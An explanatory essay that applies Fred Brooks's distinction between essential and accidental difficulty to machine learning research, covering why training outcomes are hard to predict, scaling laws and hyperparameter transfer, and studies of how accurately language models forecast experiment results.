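# Essential difficulties of machine learning research that tooling does not remove

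## Which difficulties better tools can remove

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules written out by a programmer. A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a large language model has billions of them. A training procedure changes the parameters until the model's outputs fit the examples. Researchers look for better models, procedures and data, and they mostly find out what works by trying it. They spend a good part of their time writing code for experiments, finding bugs and getting programs to run on the available machines. Better tools have made this software work quicker, and language models that write code are making it quicker still.

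How much better tools can speed up the research as a whole depends on how much of the difficulty lies in the code. In 1986 the computer scientist Fred Brooks asked the same question about software in general. He called a difficulty accidental if it comes from the tools and methods of the day, and essential if it belongs to the task itself.

### One pass through the research loop

Suppose a researcher has 10,000 photographs of birds, each labeled with the species, and a neural network (a model that chains many layers of simple arithmetic) that learns to name the species from the picture. Her question is whether the network would do better if the program mirrored half of the photographs, left to right, at random during training. Mirroring doesn't change the species, so the extra variety might help. Her experiment is to train the network once without mirroring and once with it, keep everything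 else the same, and compare the results. She then writes the code, perhaps twenty lines.

Then she starts a training run, one complete execution of the process that fits a model's parameters to data. The program feeds a small batch of photographs through the network, computes how far the outputs are from the correct names, adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many thousands of times.

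Before the run begins, she has to set the hyperparameters, which training does not adjust. The best known is the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters; the number of layers is another. The parameters also start from random values, the photographs arrive in random order, and the program picks at random which ones to mirror. A single number, the seed, determines all these random choices. If she repeats the run with only the seed changed, she usually gets a slightly different network.

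To evaluate the result she needs photographs that the network has never seen in training, so before starting she set aside 2,000 of the 10,000, in two halves. She makes decisions using the validation score, which is the share of correct answers on one half. If the network scores 81.0 per cent without mirroring and 82.2 per cent with it, she keeps mirroring. She also tries five learning rates and keeps the one with the highest validation score. Because she chose that rate for its performance on those 1,000 bird photographs, part of its lead may be luck. She therefore doesn't use the other half until she has made all her decisions. The share of correct answers there, the test score, is the fairer estimate of how the network will do on new photographs.

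The researcher still has to interpret the numbers. The gain of 1.2 points amounts to twelve photographs out of a thousand. It may have come from mirroring, a lucky seed, or another change accidentally made at the same time. She decides which explanation she believes and what to try next, then starts again with a new question.

### Brooks's distinction and his bound

When Brooks wrote *No Silver Bullet* (1986), computer hardware was improving much faster than software, and managers wanted something that would make software costs fall as hardware costs did. He predicted that no single development in technology or management would bring even a tenfold improvement in productivity, reliability or simplicity within a decade.

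Brooks based his argument on Aristotle's distinction between essence and accident. He saw the essence of a program as a structure of interlocking concepts: data sets, the relations among them, algorithms and function calls. That structure is the same in any programming language. The hard part of building software is specifying, designing and testing the structure, and writing it down is much easier. Brooks gave four reasons why the structure resists simplification: no two parts of a program are alike, so programs become more complex as they grow; programs must conform to interfaces that other people designed, often arbitrarily; users keep pressing for changes; and software has no natural shape in space that a designer could draw. In a follow-up chapter, *"No Silver Bullet" Refired* (1995), he explained that by "accidental" he meant something closer to "incidental", not "by chance" as some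 readers had thought.

Fred Brooks argued in "No Silver Bullet" that the big past gains in software productivity had all come from removing accidental difficulties. High-level programming languages let people write in terms of operations and data types instead of registers and memory addresses, and he reported that most observers credited them with at least a fivefold gain in productivity. Time-sharing gave many programmers immediate responses from one computer. Before that, they had handed in a job, waited, and lost track of what they were doing, so he counted slow turnaround as an accidental difficulty too. Unix and Interlisp, the first widely used programming environments, supplied common file formats and libraries so that programs could work together.

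The share of working time spent on accidental difficulties limits how much better tools can speed up the work. If that share is a and tools eliminate it entirely, the work goes 1/(1 − a) times as fast. Perfect tools therefore double the speed when a is one half and multiply it by ten when a is nine-tenths. Brooks stated only the nine-tenths case, that removing all accidental work cannot yield an order of magnitude unless it takes more than nine-tenths of all effort. If tools instead make the accidental part k times faster, the whole goes 1/((1 − a) + a/k) times as fast. When a is one half, a tool that does the accidental work ten times faster makes the whole about 1.8 times as fast, so an infinitely fast tool would add very little.

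In 1986, Brooks expected artificial intelligence to change none of this. He did not see how the specialized techniques of image and speech recognition would make much difference to programming, because the hard thing about building software is "deciding what to say, not saying it". He was more hopeful about expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, because they could give beginners the benefit of the best programmers' experience. But somebody first had to find experts who could explain what they did. He also considered "automatic programming", in which a computer generates a program from a statement of the problem. It already worked for sorting and some differential equations, where a few parameters describe the problem, many methods of solution are known and explicit rules choose among them. Ordinary software rarely has these properties, and Brooks found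 it hard to imagine the technique generalizing to it. Language models have since supplied much of that generality.

### Machine learning tools, and a dispute about the share

*Reducing Essential Complexity* (Ng, 2019), an October letter by Andrew Ng, a machine learning researcher who founded the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, applied the essay to his own field. Ng observed that text editors have not made writing easy because they do not help writers think through what they want to say, and that programming tools have the same limitation. He gave computer vision as a case where the essential part did shrink. Engineers used to design long pipelines of feature extractors and geometric transformations; with deep learning they collect data and train a network, so the technique "has completely changed what we design". Frameworks such as TensorFlow and PyTorch make it far easier to specify a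 network than it would be in C++. Ng thought the remaining hard part included deciding what problem to solve and designing every step from acquiring the data to deploying the model. He guessed that reusing software, trained models and data would help, but said he did not know what the key ideas would be. The letter contains no measurements, but the vision example is a good one because designing a feature pipeline was conceptual work, and deep learning removed most of it, though engineers now had to gather data and get networks to train.

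Dan Luu, a programmer, disputes the estimate behind Brooks's pessimism. Brooks held that conceptual work already took most of the time, which caps the gain from all future tools together at about twofold. In *Against essential and accidental complexity*, Luu (2020) argues that later tools have brought gains well above that. In 1995 Brooks still called his figure of "about half or less" for the accidental share an opinion, and added that measurement could in principle settle the matter. While Microsoft was building Windows 2000, a decade after Brooks's essay, a team of 5,000 people could merge only about 100 changes into the source code on a good day, and Luu thinks that better version control, better testing and faster machines could still have brought about a tenfold gain. When he broke down a data query from his own job, he put the essential part at no more than 1 per cent. He argues more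 generally that Brooks could see accidental difficulties only in tasks that people in 1986 thought worth attempting. Nobody then would have considered such a query, because they could not have stored the data or found the computing power. Luu's numbers are also estimates, from one programmer's work. The formula 1/(1 − a), where a is the accidental share, still holds, but his examples make it very doubtful that anyone can know a in advance.

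For machine learning research, then, the bound holds for a fixed piece of work. When code takes less time to write, people also attempt different experiments. A researcher who can set up in an hour what used to take a month will start asking new questions instead of just working through the old ones faster.

### Code that is instant and free of bugs

We can avoid the dispute about shares by asking whether each difficulty would remain if all code were written instantly and without bugs.

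Suppose the program in the bird experiment pairs some photographs with the wrong names, and the researcher loses two days finding out why the scores are so poor. Perfect code would have saved her those two days, so the difficulty is accidental. So are the difficulties of a library that will not install and of rewriting the program to run on eight processors at once. But even with perfect code, she would not know whether mirroring helps until she tried it. Brooks called slow turnaround accidental for the computers of his day, but her processors would still have to do the arithmetic of the training run. A difference of twelve photographs would be just as small, and might still be due to a lucky seed or to something other than the mirroring. She might also have spent a month on mirrored birds when a different question would have taught her more.

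A difficulty that survives the test can still get smaller. Some readers thought Brooks had declared the essential difficulties hopeless, and in the 1995 chapter he replied that the troubles they cause can be eased. His remedies in 1986 included buying software instead of building it, and making quick prototypes, because clients cannot say exactly what they want until they have tried a version of it.

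Fast coding helps in the same way prototypes do. *Essence and accident in language model-assisted coding* (2025) argues that programming assistants leave the essential complexity of a problem in place but reveal it sooner. A programmer describes what she wants, runs the result, sees it do the wrong thing, and learns what she had failed to specify, much faster than if she had written out the requirements and built to them. A researcher benefits similarly when she gets working experiment code within minutes and sees the same afternoon that her comparison was badly posed. She benefits less when the mistake shows only after a long run.

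### Tools that express a design and systems that make one

People who cite Brooks on language models often confuse whether tools remove a difficulty with whether an AI system that reasons about the research can handle it as well as a person or better. In *Let's talk about LLMs* (2026), a programmer who accepts the essay's argument applies it to language models. He starts from a rule of thumb in Brooks's book *The Mythical Man-Month*, that five-sixths of the time on a software task goes on things other than coding. By this rule, if a language model reduced the remaining sixth to zero, the task would go 1.2 times as fast. He concludes that language models cannot bring a tenfold gain, and adds that he spends most of his own working time finding out what people want, writing specifications, testing prototypes and reviewing.

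The limit on the gain from faster coding holds if the model only turns a finished specification into code. Brooks reasoned about compilers, editors and program generators, which help a person express a design they have already made. An agent, meaning a language model that uses tools to write code, run experiments and act on the results over many steps, may also propose the mirroring, choose what to compare it with, and judge whether twelve photographs are enough. The limit does not apply to these tasks because they are part of deciding what to express.

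One of Brooks's four recommendations for attacking the essential difficulties of software was to find and develop great designers, and he thought the gap between the best software practice and the average was very wide. He was thinking of people, but if a better human designer gets through the essential part in less time, a machine with the same ability would too. We need experiments to find out whether any existing machine has that ability, and the answer may differ from one difficulty to the next, because writing correct code and judging what a result means are separate skills.

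A task can remain hard for everyone even when some do it better. Weather is still hard to predict despite better instruments, yet some forecasters are much better than others. Similarly, an AI system might forecast the outcomes of training runs more accurately than most researchers, even if nobody can forecast them with confidence. In the bird experiment, good judgment cannot make a difference of twelve photographs stronger evidence, but it can lead a researcher or agent to rerun both versions with several new seeds before believing the difference.

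## Why the result of a training run is hard to predict

The researcher with the bird photographs had to train her network to find out whether mirroring helps. People with far more experience and far larger models also mostly learn what a change does by training a model with it.

### No formula from design to score

A structural engineer can work out from the drawings roughly what load a bridge will bear. Nobody has a comparable calculation that starts from a network's design, data and hyperparameters and gives its test score. Yet nothing about the process is secret. Researchers use the word loss for the error that training reduces. For a language model, it measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. At each step the program computes the gradient, which gives for every parameter how the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. It then applies the rule

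new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that training is hard to predict because it is complex, even though a researcher can write the update rule down exactly and record every parameter at every step. The gradient at one step depends on where all the earlier steps left the parameters, each parameter's gradient depends on the values of the others, and the training data have no simple description. One step is easy to calculate, but the only general way to get the result of a hundred thousand steps is to run them. They expect a theory to emerge, but concede that people still find training methods largely by trial and error and that theory plays little part in daily practice.

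### Effects that depend on the rest of the design

The lack of a formula would matter less if each design choice had a fixed effect, because researchers could then measure the choices one at a time and combine the results. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this for language models. It measured how much each of several well-known improvements reduces the compute, or processor work, that a model needs to reach a fixed loss. The baseline was an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one piece at a time. Multiplying the separate gains predicts a 21.7-fold reduction in compute, but a model with all the improvements achieved only a 7.9-fold reduction. Presumably some of the improvements fix the same weakness, so combining them adds no further gain.

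The best hyperparameters can depend heavily on the network's design. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang and colleagues (2022) trained a small image network at widths from 256 to 8,192 units per layer. With the usual way of setting up a network, the best learning rate shifted by about a factor of ten over that range. The best rate for the narrowest network gave very bad results on the widest, so comparing the two at that rate would have made width look harmful.

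### Published improvements in a common test

By 2021 researchers had proposed dozens of modifications to the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, but few had come into wide use. To find out why, Narang, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, reimplemented the modifications in one codebase. Nearly all the variants used the same hyperparameters, and most had about as many parameters, or needed about as much arithmetic, as an unmodified baseline with 223 million parameters. Each model trained for 524,288 steps to fill gaps in web text, then trained further on three language tasks. The team trained separate models to translate English into German. To see how much results varied by chance, they also ran the first eighth of the gap-filling stage five times for every variant.

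Most modifications brought no meaningful gain. Of the 51 variants reported, 15 finished the first stage with a lower loss than the baseline's 1.838, seven of them by less than 0.02. Most of the modifications that helped made the model larger or slower, had originally been developed in the same codebase, or were small changes, such as a different activation function (the simple non-linear operation inside a layer).

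Narang and colleagues also considered more mundane explanations. They might have programmed the modifications wrongly, so they wrote to the inventors of 12 techniques. Six replied, and all six confirmed the code was correct. Poor tuning might also have held some variants back, so they tried 25 configurations of one of them, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Only two did better than the original configuration. The best reduced the loss after the shorter run from 2.40 to 2.265, which was still worse than the plain Transformer's 2.182. They concluded that many improvements probably depend on the code and tasks their inventors used. However, they ran this test on only one variant, so poor tuning may still have held back others.

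In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 19 newer modifications on models of 1.2 billion parameters, comparing average accuracy on twelve language benchmarks. They estimated the noise from three baseline runs with different seeds. Six modifications scored clearly above the baseline, six clearly below, and seven fell within the noise. With 19 comparisons at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the chance of at least one false success is about 62 per cent, so they also applied a stricter threshold, which two improvements passed.

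In a follow-up test at 3 billion parameters, up from 1.2 billion, HybridNorm failed to train with any of three seeds. It normalizes some signals (rescales them to a workable range) after a layer instead of before it, which lets their variation grow with depth, and the larger model had 28 layers instead of 24. Softpick, which had led at 1.2 billion with a gain of 0.9 points, came sixth. First place went to a combination of changes that had been indistinguishable from the baseline in the smaller test. All seven promising candidates that finished training at 3 billion beat the baseline, so the smaller test was a fair guide to whether a change helps but a poor one to how much. The new ranking is uncertain because it comes from single runs.

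Both studies tested modifications by adding them to an existing recipe without retuning it, so some that failed might have worked with a recipe tuned for them. One method that broke down at 3 billion parameters had originally succeeded in a model with 671 billion, in a fuller version that Zhao and colleagues' code could not support.

### Effects that change with size

The advantage of Transformers over LSTMs depends on the scale at which one measures it. Gundlach and colleagues found that a Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one. They estimated the advantage at about 77 times at the compute levels of 2017. Undoing four later refinements of the Transformer, however, increased the compute needed by about the same factor at every size they tried. A researcher who has run one small experiment doesn't know whether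 the benefit of her change will grow with scale or stay the same. Gundlach and colleagues add that some ideas might even harm small models and help large ones.

The ranking of two designs can also change with scale. *What Matters in Linearizing Language Models?* (2025) compares substitutes for attention, the part of a Transformer that relates each word to the others, that need less computation. It ranks them by how much of the original model's performance they recover. xLSTM came first at 140 million and 360 million parameters, but Gated DeltaNet overtook it at 1.7 billion. For systems that recommend content to users, *Kunlun* (2026) reports two designs that tied in the smallest test, each 0.31 per cent better than a baseline. With thirty times the compute, the gains were 0.79 and 0.50 per cent. The better design was the paper's own, so the researchers had a reason to tune it well.

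### Which ideas get tested

Researchers run experiments on questions they are unsure about. They have no reason to test whether a bird classifier improves when half its labels are wrong. A change that reliably helps soon becomes part of the standard recipe, as the two Transformer studies illustrate. The successes of 2021 included an activation function called SwiGLU and a simplified normalization called RMSNorm. Zhao and colleagues' baseline already contained both, so every new idea had to improve on a design that was already better. GeGLU, a close relative of SwiGLU and another success of 2021, made no measurable difference when it replaced SwiGLU.

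The remaining ideas mostly have small effects. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had language models propose and carry out 288 changes to solutions for eight data-science competitions. Although they asked for half of the changes to make the score worse, most changes moved it only modestly. Whether the smallest effects were positive or negative may have depended on the particular split of the data. Five AI models forecast the results, and the best model's forecasts accounted for about half of the variation.

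### What researchers can predict

Once researchers have measured a recipe at several sizes, they can often predict its loss at a larger one. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, use the standard form

loss = floor + u/p^i + v/d^k,

where p is the number of parameters, d the amount of training data, and the other quantities are numbers that researchers fit to their runs. The floor is the loss that would remain however large the model and the data became. Compute is proportional to p × d. A given budget goes furthest when the two fractions shrink in step, and the part of the loss above the floor then falls as compute^−(ik/(i + k)), a power law. (How to divide the budget between parameters and data was itself in dispute, with conflicting answers in 2020 and 2022.) Gundlach and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.093 for their Transformer. At that rate, halving the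 part above the floor takes about 1,700 times as much compute.

Earlier work had found scaling laws unreliable for models below about 100 million parameters. Lourie and colleagues recovered them down to 4 million, but only by trying many hyperparameter combinations at each size. They found no usable law with 4 or 16 combinations, a rough one with 64, and an accurate one with 256. A law fitted to models of 4 to 34 million parameters remained accurate at 268 million. At larger sizes, separate fits to the same kind of data gave increasingly different predictions, mainly because the floor that the curve approaches is hard to estimate from small models.

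The second regularity is that hyperparameters tuned on a small network can carry over to a larger one if they are scaled correctly. Yang and colleagues explain the idea with a sum of n random numbers that average zero. The typical size of the sum grows as √n, so a multiplier c that keeps the result in a useful range has to shrink as 1/√n. If we write c = α/√n and tune α instead, the best α approaches a fixed value as n grows, so we can find it with little compute by using a small n. Their method scales a network's starting values and learning rates on the same principle. With Adam, a common procedure for turning gradients into updates, the learning rate of the inner layers falls in proportion to 1/width. Yang and colleagues tuned a model of 40 million parameters, copied the settings to one of 6.7 billion, and beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of that size. The tuning took 7 per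 cent as much compute as the main training run. They warned that settings meant to stop a model from memorizing its examples do not carry over, and that other data or tasks may need new values.

muP, a method for carrying a learning rate over from small models to large ones, is better supported than the explanation of why it works. In *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026), the same learning rate, out of eight tried, was best for all four models, which ranged from 0.24 to 8.02 billion parameters. But in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025), Kosson, Welborn and colleagues found that the assumptions behind muP hold only briefly at the start of training. They attribute the later stability to weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters. Larger models also train well with a wider range of hyperparameters. Lourie and colleagues found that 7.9 per cent of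 random hyperparameter combinations came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, and 28.1 per cent did at 134 million.

The rules for transferring settings from small runs to large ones also have limits. Longer runs favour smaller learning rates, according to *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026), even where the best rate no longer depends on width. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) extends the rules to changes in run length, with runs of up to 7.2 billion parameters. *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026) carried settings from a small image collection to a much larger one. The settings worked about as well as a rival method on three networks, but a fourth network, which had a deep stage, learned poorly.

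### Two recipes whose curves cross

A researcher cannot use either regularity to predict whether a new idea will work. Hyperparameter transfer gives good settings for a large version of a design she has already chosen. The power law describes a recipe she has already run at several sizes, and a new idea may change the exponent, the floor or the numbers u and v, so she has to measure them again.

Suppose a researcher compares two training recipes, and C is a run's compute divided by the compute of her small test. Recipe A has a loss of 4.0 × C^−0.10, and recipe B has a loss of 3.6 × C^−0.08. For simplicity, the loss floor is zero for both.

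| C | Loss of A | Loss of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 3.60 |
| 10 | 3.18 | 2.99 |
| 100 | 2.52 | 2.49 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 2.07 |

Suppose the ratio of method A's loss to method B's is (4.0/3.6)C^-0.02, where C is compute as a multiple of what a small test uses. B has the lower loss in the small test and still does with a hundred times the compute. The curves cross where C^0.02 = 4.0/3.6, which gives C = (4.0/3.6)^50, or about 194. At C = 1,000, A has the lower loss.

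She could run both recipes at C = 1 and C = 10, estimate the exponents and calculate the crossing. But if she estimates A's exponent as 0.095 instead of 0.10, the predicted crossing moves to about 1,100, and B appears to win narrowly at 1,000. An error of just over one per cent in a single measured loss can shift the exponent that much.

Lourie and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared Transformers that normalize before each layer's main operation with Transformers that normalize after it. They trained at least 128 configurations of each design at each of three sizes. Normalizing first scaled better over the range they tested. When they extrapolated the curves, normalizing afterwards eventually did better if each design had its own floor, but never if the designs shared one. They recommended normalizing first, partly because the alternative was harder to tune at every size.

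*DataDecide* (2025) compared ways of choosing training data and found that eight methods of extrapolating power laws were no more efficient than ranking the candidates by small runs of a single size, which did well overall. The candidates' trends often seemed to cross, but real crossings were hard to tell from noise. The best kind of small test can also depend on the model's design. In *Predictable Scaling* (2026), the best forecast for each of four recommendation models came from a different way of shrinking the experiment.

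Even a perfect forecast of a model's loss would not fully predict its abilities. In Zhao and colleagues' test, a Transformer with a modified attention step had a loss only 2.4 per cent above the baseline, but its benchmark accuracy was 16 points lower. Lourie and colleagues assume that models trained on the same data have similar abilities if their losses are equal, and this held for their own two designs. Zhao and colleagues' result suggests that the assumption can fail when the attention step is changed.

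### Inherent, or a missing theory?

The strongest argument for an inherent limit comes from mathematics. Caro (2021), in *Undecidability of Learnability*, proved that, for several standard definitions of learning, no general procedure can decide whether a proposed learning model will succeed. His proofs construct models whose success depends on questions no algorithm can settle in general, such as whether a given program ever stops. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) draws on chaos theory and the theory of computation to make a related point, that a process can follow exact rules and still be unpredictable over the long term. A computation is irreducible if there is no quicker way to get its result than to carry out its steps. If training is like that, an exact forecast takes as much computation as the run.

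These arguments are weaker than they look. A procedure that fails on Caro's specially built models might work well on the networks people actually train. Even if the details of a run are irreducible, its overall result may still be predictable, just as a gas's pressure can be predicted without tracking every molecule.

Simon and colleagues argue for the other view. Researchers control every ingredient of a training run and can measure all of it, so they can test a proposed law quickly and cleanly. Other fields have also had working technology before theory, as when engineers built steam engines before thermodynamics explained them. Machine learning already has a small example of useful theory in hyperparameter transfer, which grew out of mathematical work on infinitely wide networks and has replaced much expensive trial and error.

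The view that prediction is hard because we lack a theory has the better evidence for broad quantities, such as the loss of a familiar recipe at ten times the size, since some of those predictions already work. But the choice between two new ideas often depends on differences of a point or less, and Simon and colleagues do not expect their theory to describe every detail. Perfect code would supply neither the theory nor the missing detail, so the difficulty is essential in Brooks's sense whichever view is right.

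A better theory would also change which experiments people run. For example, once researchers could transfer a learning rate from a small model to a large one, they had less reason to search for it at full size and could use the compute to test things they were still unsure about.

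## How well AI systems forecast experimental results

A correct forecast makes a training run unnecessary. If the researcher with the bird photographs already knew that mirroring would add 1.2 points, she could switch it on and use her processor to test something she didn't know. Even a rough forecast would help her pick the most promising of ten ideas when she has time to test only one. She has no formula for picking it, but an experienced colleague might make a good guess from the code and the data, and so might a language model trained on many papers, programs and logs. Such guesses matter more now that agents propose ideas and write the code much faster than processors can train the models.

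### Five models and 269 ideas

Bansal and colleagues collected their 288 changes using eight past contests on Kaggle, a site that hosts data-science competitions with public leaderboards. For each contest, they chose a starting solution that scored near the middle. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 each proposed four changes to it, wrote the code and trained the result, then proposed two further changes to each of their four new solutions. One change, averaging two models' predictions, cut the error in one contest from 0.432 to 0.361. The team kept 269 of the changes after dropping failed runs and unusable forecasts.

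Claude Opus 5.5 and GLM-5.3 made forecasts alongside these three models. Each model received the task, the current code and its score, the idea, and the changed lines of code, then predicted the new score. Because the contests use different units, Bansal and colleagues divided every score change by the standard deviation of the measured score changes in that contest.

| Forecaster | R² | Slope | Direction right |
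|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 69% |

R² is calculated by plotting each idea's forecast change against its measured change and fitting a straight line to the points. It is the share of the variation in the forecasts that the line accounts for, from 0 if the line explains nothing to 1 if every point lies on it. It equals the square of the correlation, so an R² of 0.49 corresponds to a correlation of 0.7. A model whose forecasts were all exactly half the true change would still have an R² of 1, but the line's slope of 0.5 would show the error. Opus 5.5's slope was 0.61, so ideas that improved the score by two standard deviations had an average forecast of about 1.2 standard deviations.

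Bansal and colleagues read the slopes below 1 as a sign that all five models underestimate large changes. Someone choosing an experiment needs to know how large a change to expect given the forecast, which can be estimated by dividing R² by the slope. A forecast change of one standard deviation went with a measured change of about 0.8 standard deviations for Opus 5.5 and 0.6 for Kimi K3, so the models' forecasts were too extreme to be right on average. The two findings are compatible because a forecaster who knows only part of what decides a result will miss some large changes, and has to keep her forecasts modest if she wants them to be right on average.

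The models predicted the direction of a change better than its size, and all five did better still when Bansal and colleagues left out changes smaller than a quarter of a standard deviation. They also misjudged some large effects. When asked for a change that would harm a dog-breed classifier, GPT-6 Astra proposed making the penalty on large parameters ten times stronger. Opus 5.5 forecast that the score would fall by 1.29 standard deviations, but it rose by 1.00.

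Forecast accuracy varied widely between contests. Opus 5.5 reached an R² of 0.94 on classifying toxic comments and 0.39 on dog breeds. GPT-6 Astra reached 0.81 on a contest with tabular data and 0.02 on classifying leaves. Each contest had at most 36 ideas, so a few large score changes can shift these R² values a lot. In a contest about online requests for free pizza, for example, Fable 5.1 suggested a column showing who gave the pizza, if known. The score rose by 2.75 standard deviations, presumably because a request with a known giver had succeeded. Opus 5.5 forecast a rise of 2.96, and Kimi K3 forecast a small fall. A forecaster can predict that rise from the description of the data, without knowing much about how networks train.

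### What a forecast is worth in runs

Bansal and colleagues give a rule that the idea a model ranks highest brings, on average, √R² times the gain of the best idea. The rule assumes that forecasts and measured gains are jointly normal, with correlation r = √R². If an idea's forecast is z standard deviations above the average forecast, its measured gain is then, on average, r × z standard deviations above the average gain.

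Among ten ideas, the highest forecast and the largest measured gain are each, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above their respective means. A forecaster with an R² of 0.49 has a correlation of 0.7 with the measured gains, so the idea it ranks first has an average gain of 0.7 × 1.54, or about 1.08 standard deviations above the mean. The figure would be about 0.55 for Kimi K3 and is zero for a random choice. Without a forecast, a researcher would have to run four or five random ideas and keep the best to reach 1.08.

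Forecasts become more valuable when ideas are easy to generate. The best of 100 ideas lies about 2.51 standard deviations above average, so the same forecaster would get a result about 1.76 standard deviations above average by running only the idea she ranks highest. That is more than she would get from the best of ten ideas picked at random.

The rule measures gains relative to the average idea, which may lower the score. If the average idea lowers the score by one standard deviation, the forecaster's first choice out of ten barely improves it. The measured changes also don't look normally distributed, since most are near zero and a few are very large. The team asked for harmful ideas as well as helpful ones, so the ideas probably varied more in quality than those on a researcher's own shortlist, which makes them easier to tell apart. The contests were small problems with runs of at most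 15 minutes, so the figure of 0.49 may not hold for experiments on large language models.

### How much of the error is chance

Each of these ideas was run only once, so nobody knows how much of the variation a perfect forecaster could have explained. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) estimated the part due to chance in a similar test. The TasteVal benchmark compares AI models with human experts on experimental taste, meaning skill at designing experiments and interpreting the results once the problem is given. The model or expert decides which experiments to run on one H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, and a separate coding agent carries them out.

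Jaffe and Sherburn tested forecasting on 1,173 experiments from 120 attempts at four of the benchmark's tasks. A model read the task, the description of an experiment, and the earlier experiments of the same attempt with their scores, then forecast the validation score. The error measure divides the miss by the average size of the score changes earlier in the attempt. For example, if the score had changed by 0.02 on average and the forecast missed by 0.01, the scaled error is 0.5. Each error is capped at 2 so that a few very large misses cannot dominate the average.

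Using the last score as the forecast gives an error of 0.608, and using the best score so far gives 0.561. To estimate the lowest possible error, Jaffe and Sherburn reran 24 experiments nine times each with new seeds. They calculated that a forecaster who knew the true average score of every experiment would still have an error of 0.211, the noise floor. The real floor is probably higher, because the coding agent may implement the same description in slightly different ways, and they did not measure that variation. Bansal and colleagues did check for it in their contests. When two models implemented the same 66 ideas, 58 pairs of results came within a quarter of a standard deviation of each other. Most of the other eight involved vague ideas or failed runs.

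Models' forecasting error is about 0.41, which closes half the gap between 0.608 and the noise floor of 0.211. If the baseline is instead the error from repeating the best score, they have closed a little over two-fifths of the gap. The error has fallen by about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo, and Jaffe and Sherburn's fitted curve closes 90 per cent of the gap by October 2030, with an interval from October 2029 to December 2031. They fixed the end of the curve at the noise floor, so the projected date is not evidence that models will reach it.

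### Learning from earlier runs

A model can use a laboratory's records of its own experiments to forecast new ones. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 2,653 records of experiments that had taken about 172,000 hours on H100 chips, across nine research settings. They asked Claude Opus 5 to forecast the gain from new changes, once with no records and once with records from the same setting in its prompt. They scored the forecasts by rank correlation, which is 1 when the model puts the changes in the right order and 0 when its order is no better than chance.

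| Setting | Records in the prompt | Rank correlation without records | With records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training a small language model | 320 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Pre-training a diffusion language model | 536 | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| Teaching a small model mathematics from a larger one | 180 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Reinforcement learning for coding | 34 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Making a finished model run faster | 457 | 0.54 | 0.88 |

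The coding setting had by far the fewest records, so its low score may say as much about the records as about reinforcement learning.

Records from other settings helped less, raising the average rank correlation across five pre-training recipes from 0.63 to 0.73. They could also lead to wrong forecasts. Most of the records showed gains from variants of Muon, a method for turning gradients into updates, so a simple statistical method that copies the results of similar changes forecast a gain of 0.018 for a Muon variant in a recipe called Nanochat. But Nanochat already used Muon, and the change made the result worse by 0.036. Opus 5, without any records, forecast that the result would get worse by 0.035.

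Wang and colleagues compared 13 language models on the first setting. The weakest model with records (0.638) did better than the strongest without them (0.621). Raising one model's reasoning effort from low to maximum without records improved its score only from 0.609 to 0.648.

### Forecasts from the start of a run

Researchers also forecast while a run is under way, watching the first part of the curve and stopping runs that look hopeless. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, tested whether language models can make such forecasts, using 682 logged runs. The model saw the first fifth of a run, along with its settings, a description and extracts from the code, and forecast the rest. The skill score is 1 minus the ratio of the forecast's error to the error from repeating the last value seen, so 0 means no better than repeating that value and 1 means a perfect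 forecast.

In pre-training, where a language model first learns from general text, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.70. The best curve-fitting program, which uses only the numbers, scored 0.66. Pre-training loss curves are smooth, so a forecaster can predict most of the result from their early shape. In fine-tuning, which trains the model further on a narrower set of examples, the best language models scored 0.63 to 0.65 and the curve-fitting program scored 0.55.

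Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, was much harder to forecast. Opus 5 scored 0.43, GPT-5.6 Sol 0.35 and the best curve fitter 0.13. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had matched GPT-5.6 Sol on fine-tuning, scored −0.15, worse than repeating the last value. Reward curves are noisy, and the description and code helped more here, raising Opus 5's score from 0.33 to 0.43.

Similar past runs improved the forecasts, as they had for Wang and colleagues. When Zhao, Li and colleagues added the three most similar runs from a database of 1,726 to the prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol's error fell by 39 per cent. With a database of 17 runs, the error fell by only about 10 per cent because the database seldom held a close match, and that reduction may be due to chance.

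The forecasts can save compute. GPT-5.6 Sol was given groups of pre-training runs that differed in settings such as the learning rate, and it picked one run per group to continue after the first fifth of training. On average, the gap between the chosen run's final loss and the best in its group was within 1 per cent of the group's range. This took 33.5 per cent less compute on one collection of runs, and 42.6 per cent less on another, than continuing as many of the leading runs as were needed to do as well. For fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the forecasts were no better than continuing the leading runs.

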